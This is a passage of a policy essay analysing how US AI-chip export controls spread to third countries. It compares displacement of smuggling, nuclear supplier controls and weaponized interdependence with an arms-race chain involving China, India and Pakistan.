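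The controls look more like a hub with spokes than a chain, with Washington at the center and separate license terms for each country. The third countries mostly dealt with Washington. India asked for a better position, the UAE offered investment, Singapore let US inspectors in, and Poland complained that it had been treated worse than other allies. None of these governments was responding to a danger from a neighbor's data centers.

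From the start, Washington could pressure a government through that country's companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* describes an October 2022 rule that let the United States tighten restrictions on a company if its government blocked American checks on how buyers used their goods. The November 2026 rule's threats against countries that tolerate evasion go further but work the same way.

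Third-country governments do watch one another, but usually to compare the terms of their US chip access. Poland wanted the same treatment as Germany, but not because it feared German chips. A state in an arms race wants to offset its neighbor's gains, whereas Poland would have been content for Germany to keep its access as long as Poland got the same.

### How controls can move from state to state

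Displacement helps explain why the list of restricted countries kept growing. When BIS closes one route to China, some buyers look for another through a different country, which gives BIS a reason to restrict that country too. A hub-and-spoke model alone doesn't explain this growth, because a center that decides everything could have settled the list once.

In another invented example, Chinese companies buy 10,000 forbidden chips a year through three countries: 6,000 through A, 3,000 through B and 1,000 through C. The regulator restricts any country that handles more than 4,000 of these chips a year. When a country is restricted, 80 percent of its purchases move to unrestricted countries, in proportion to the trade each already has. The rest stay because some smugglers find ways around the restriction.

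Only A is above 4,000, so the regulator restricts it, and 4,800 purchases move to B and C. B has three times as much of this trade as C, so it receives 3,600 and C receives 1,200. That brings B to 6,600 and C to 2,200. The regulator now restricts B, and 80 percent of its purchases, or 5,280, move to C, the only one still unrestricted. That brings C to 7,480, so the regulator restricts it as well.

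| Stage | A | B | C | All forbidden purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| After the restriction on A | 1,200 | 6,600 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| After the restriction on B | 1,200 | 1,320 | 7,480 | 10,000 |
| After the restriction on C | 1,200 | 1,320 | 1,496 | 4,016 |

B and C were both under the limit at the start, and the regulator would not have restricted them if it had not restricted A. The restrictions spread from A to B to C because of smugglers and their customers. This could look like a chain from outside, but B did not react to A, and C had no reason to fear B. The order depended on where the smugglers and their customers could do business, so there is no reason to expect it to follow the line from China to India to Pakistan.

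In this example, the restrictions on A and B prevent no forbidden purchases. The total falls only when buyers have no unrestricted country left to move to. If the regulator had restricted all three countries on the first day, 80 percent of the purchases would have ended at once, leaving 2,000, about half as many as under the step-by-step approach. This is probably the best argument for requiring licenses worldwide, as the diffusion rule did. The drawback is that C would be restricted because of 1,000 chips.

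The result depends heavily on how much of the trade moves. If less than about 22 percent moves, B stays under the limit and only A faces a restriction. If between 22 and 46 percent moves, the restrictions reach B but not C. Nobody knows the real figure, and it probably differs between kinds of business. A shell company that orders servers can reopen in another country within weeks, while the owner of a billion-dollar data center can't move it.

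### Comparison with the actual lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often explained its rules in terms of displacement. In 2023 it cited Chinese companies that were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In its November 2026 rule, it called the risk of diversion in the five newly listed countries "unacceptable". The word implies a limit like the 4,000 in the example, but BIS has not published one.

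Buyers can also use a gap in the rules without changing countries. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) reported that Chinese subsidiaries abroad may have done so during the year when it was unclear whether the license requirement applied to them. Chinese companies had earlier done something similar by renting chips they could not buy.

The table compares the four main steps with what displacement would lead one to expect.

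| Year | Where BIS required licenses for AI chips | Does displacement explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | China | It is the starting point |
| 2023 | The countries on older weapons lists, including the Gulf states | Partly: BIS was worried about rerouting, but left out Malaysia and Singapore |
| 2025 | Everywhere, with exemptions for close allies (never enforced) | Only as an attempt to get ahead of the smugglers |
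| 2026 | The same older lists, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Largely for the Southeast Asian states, not obviously for Brazil |

The biggest difficulty with the idea that chip controls spread through a chain is the order in which countries came under them. A regulator who went by the size of the trade would have started with the electronics hubs of Southeast Asia rather than the old weapons lists. BDO's *United States export control rules on semiconductors and advanced ICs*, a summary by an accounting firm, counts 40 countries under the 2023 controls, and many of them were unlikely ever to handle a shipment of H100s.

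Restrictions in the example also only grow, while the US has sometimes loosened the real ones. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend toward tighter controls since 2022 but describes the expansion as "in fits and starts". BIS dropped the worldwide limits in May 2025 because industry and foreign governments objected, not because diversion had fallen. It upgraded the UAE's status in July 2026 as a reward for military cooperation.

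In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its review of some chip sales to China. Displacement doesn't explain that decision. The easing should have reduced the need for further restrictions, at least on the chips that Chinese companies could now hope to buy legally, but BIS tightened the controls on Malaysia ten months later.

Displacement also doesn't explain why American companies are exempt from the license requirement in Malaysia. Industrial policy and diplomacy seem to have shaped the lists at least as much as smugglers' movements did.

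If displacement matters as much as BIS implies, India is more exposed than its good standing suggests. It is one of the largest markets where a local company can still buy AI chips without a license, so some buyers who can no longer use Malaysia or Singapore may try Mumbai or Hyderabad. The Secretary of Commerce could then add India to the list because of what happened in Malaysia, even if Pakistan was not involved.

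### Nuclear supplier controls

Nuclear export controls are a closer parallel to chip controls than the arms race is. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. Buyers in many countries faced stricter terms because of India's test.

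As with chips, the restrictions limited access to a technology, and the suppliers, not the buyers' rivals, extended them to other countries. Buyers could likewise accept inspections, look for a less strict supplier or try to build the technology themselves. India largely chose to build its own reactors, as it later did with the PARAM supercomputer.

Chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods, because their production is more concentrated. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. The nuclear suppliers had to agree among themselves, because a buyer refused by one could go to another, whereas the United States can do much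 more alone to restrict chips.

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would make the chip controls more like the nuclear system. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI. The plan starts with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then adds random audits and records of who holds each chip. Better tracking would also slow displacement, because the regulator would have less reason to restrict B and C if fewer forbidden purchases could move there unnoticed from A.

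The parallel with nuclear export controls has limits. Nuclear suppliers restricted India in the 1970s for its own actions, whereas BIS restricted Malaysia for what Chinese companies might do there. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group decide by consensus, which protects buyers from sudden changes, while BIS can change its lists overnight. International inspectors check nuclear plants, but American officials check AI chips. The world also has only a few hundred nuclear power reactors, while companies use millions of AI chips for ordinary business. A license system that is tolerable for reactors could be a serious burden on a cloud company that orders new servers every month.

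### Weaponized interdependence

The supplier parallel shows how controls spread, while Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence explains why the United States could impose them almost alone. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

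Farrell and Newman argue that a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic in economic networks. Companies tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because a large network is more useful and an experienced supplier is usually better. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways, even though nobody designed it as one. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can observe every cell. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

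A government also needs suitable laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, with the internet. The United States and its European allies could monitor SWIFT and exclude banks from it, as long as they agreed. American agencies could collect a great deal of information on the internet, but had no legal means of making American companies cut other countries off.

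The United States has both the hubs of the chip trade and the laws to control them. Its license requirement is a chokepoint because it lets Washington block sales. The panopticon effect, the ability to monitor the trade, gets less attention but may last longer. Through licensing, BIS learns who is buying the chips, while Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Washington for the names.

The theory also helps explain some of the diffusion rule's rankings. Farrell and Newman warn that the greatest risk to American power comes from allies that control important parts of a network, or could build their own. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea makes much of the memory in AI chips. The rule put all three in the top tier. Thailand and Portugal, which have nothing comparable to withhold, were in the middle tier. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Ireland and New Zealand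 were also in the top tier.

China controls a hub of its own in rare earths, and its mineral restrictions fit Farrell and Newman's prediction that states facing pressure will try to turn network effects back on the stronger power. India is connected to both the US and Chinese hubs, so it sits between China and the United States, not between China and Pakistan as it would in a chain of arsenal buildups.

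Farrell and Newman also expect some states to withdraw from a network that has become dangerous, but only when the harms of staying outweigh the benefits. India's plan for its own GPU is a small step in that direction. Most third states have decided the network is worth staying in and have bargained over their place in it.

The theory is less useful for predicting whom Washington will restrict. It explains why BIS could have put a license requirement on either India or Malaysia in November 2026, but not why it chose Malaysia. American agencies also don't always agree on how to use their power. In March 2026, for example, the Commerce Department withdrew its draft for worldwide licensing after two weeks. Farrell and Newman say more about countries whose institutions are too weak or fragmented to use a hub than about a government that has the institutions but can't decide how to use them.

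### The case for the chain

One could still argue that four years is too short to rule out a chain. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, India tested a device in 1974, and Pakistan followed in 1998. In 1968, four years after China's test, an observer would have found no evidence that a Chinese bomb would lead to a Pakistani one.

They could add that the export controls are part of a larger US buildup. The United States is building far more compute than anyone else and using AI in its armed forces while keeping the best chips from China. China has responded by making its own chips, and Huawei could be making many times more of them by 2030, according to Epoch AI's optimistic estimate. If the Chinese military gets a share, India will want to keep up, and that will concern Pakistan.

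The last step also has a precedent. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, made an exception for India so that it could import reactors and fuel. Pakistani officials feared that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Einhorn and Sidhu record that Pakistan was concerned about cooperation between India and the United States after that agreement, and that it demanded general criteria instead of exceptions for one country. India's easier access to AI chips is a similar privilege, and compute also has both civilian and military uses.

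The argument about time is good, and nothing since 2022 can refute it. The argument about the American buildup is weaker as a claim about export controls. If the United States had put AI into its armed forces and sold chips freely to China, Beijing would still have been alarmed, and it would have had more compute with which to alarm India. The controls therefore weaken the chain in the short run. They could strengthen it later if they speed up China's chip industry so much that China ends up with more compute than it would have bought from Nvidia, but Huawei's output is still far too small for that to happen soon.

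Even then, the effect might not follow the expected order. China could sell its surplus chips to Pakistan, which has long bought Chinese weapons, and India would then be reacting to Pakistan. The 2008 precedent doesn't quite fit the chain either. Pakistan objected to a favor that the United States had arranged for India, and its complaint had little to do with China's arsenal.

Better evidence for a chain would be an Indian defense plan that cited Chinese military compute as a reason to buy AI chips. The closest thing so far is the C-DAC official's remark about a "wake-up call", which was about an order by President Biden, not anything China had built.
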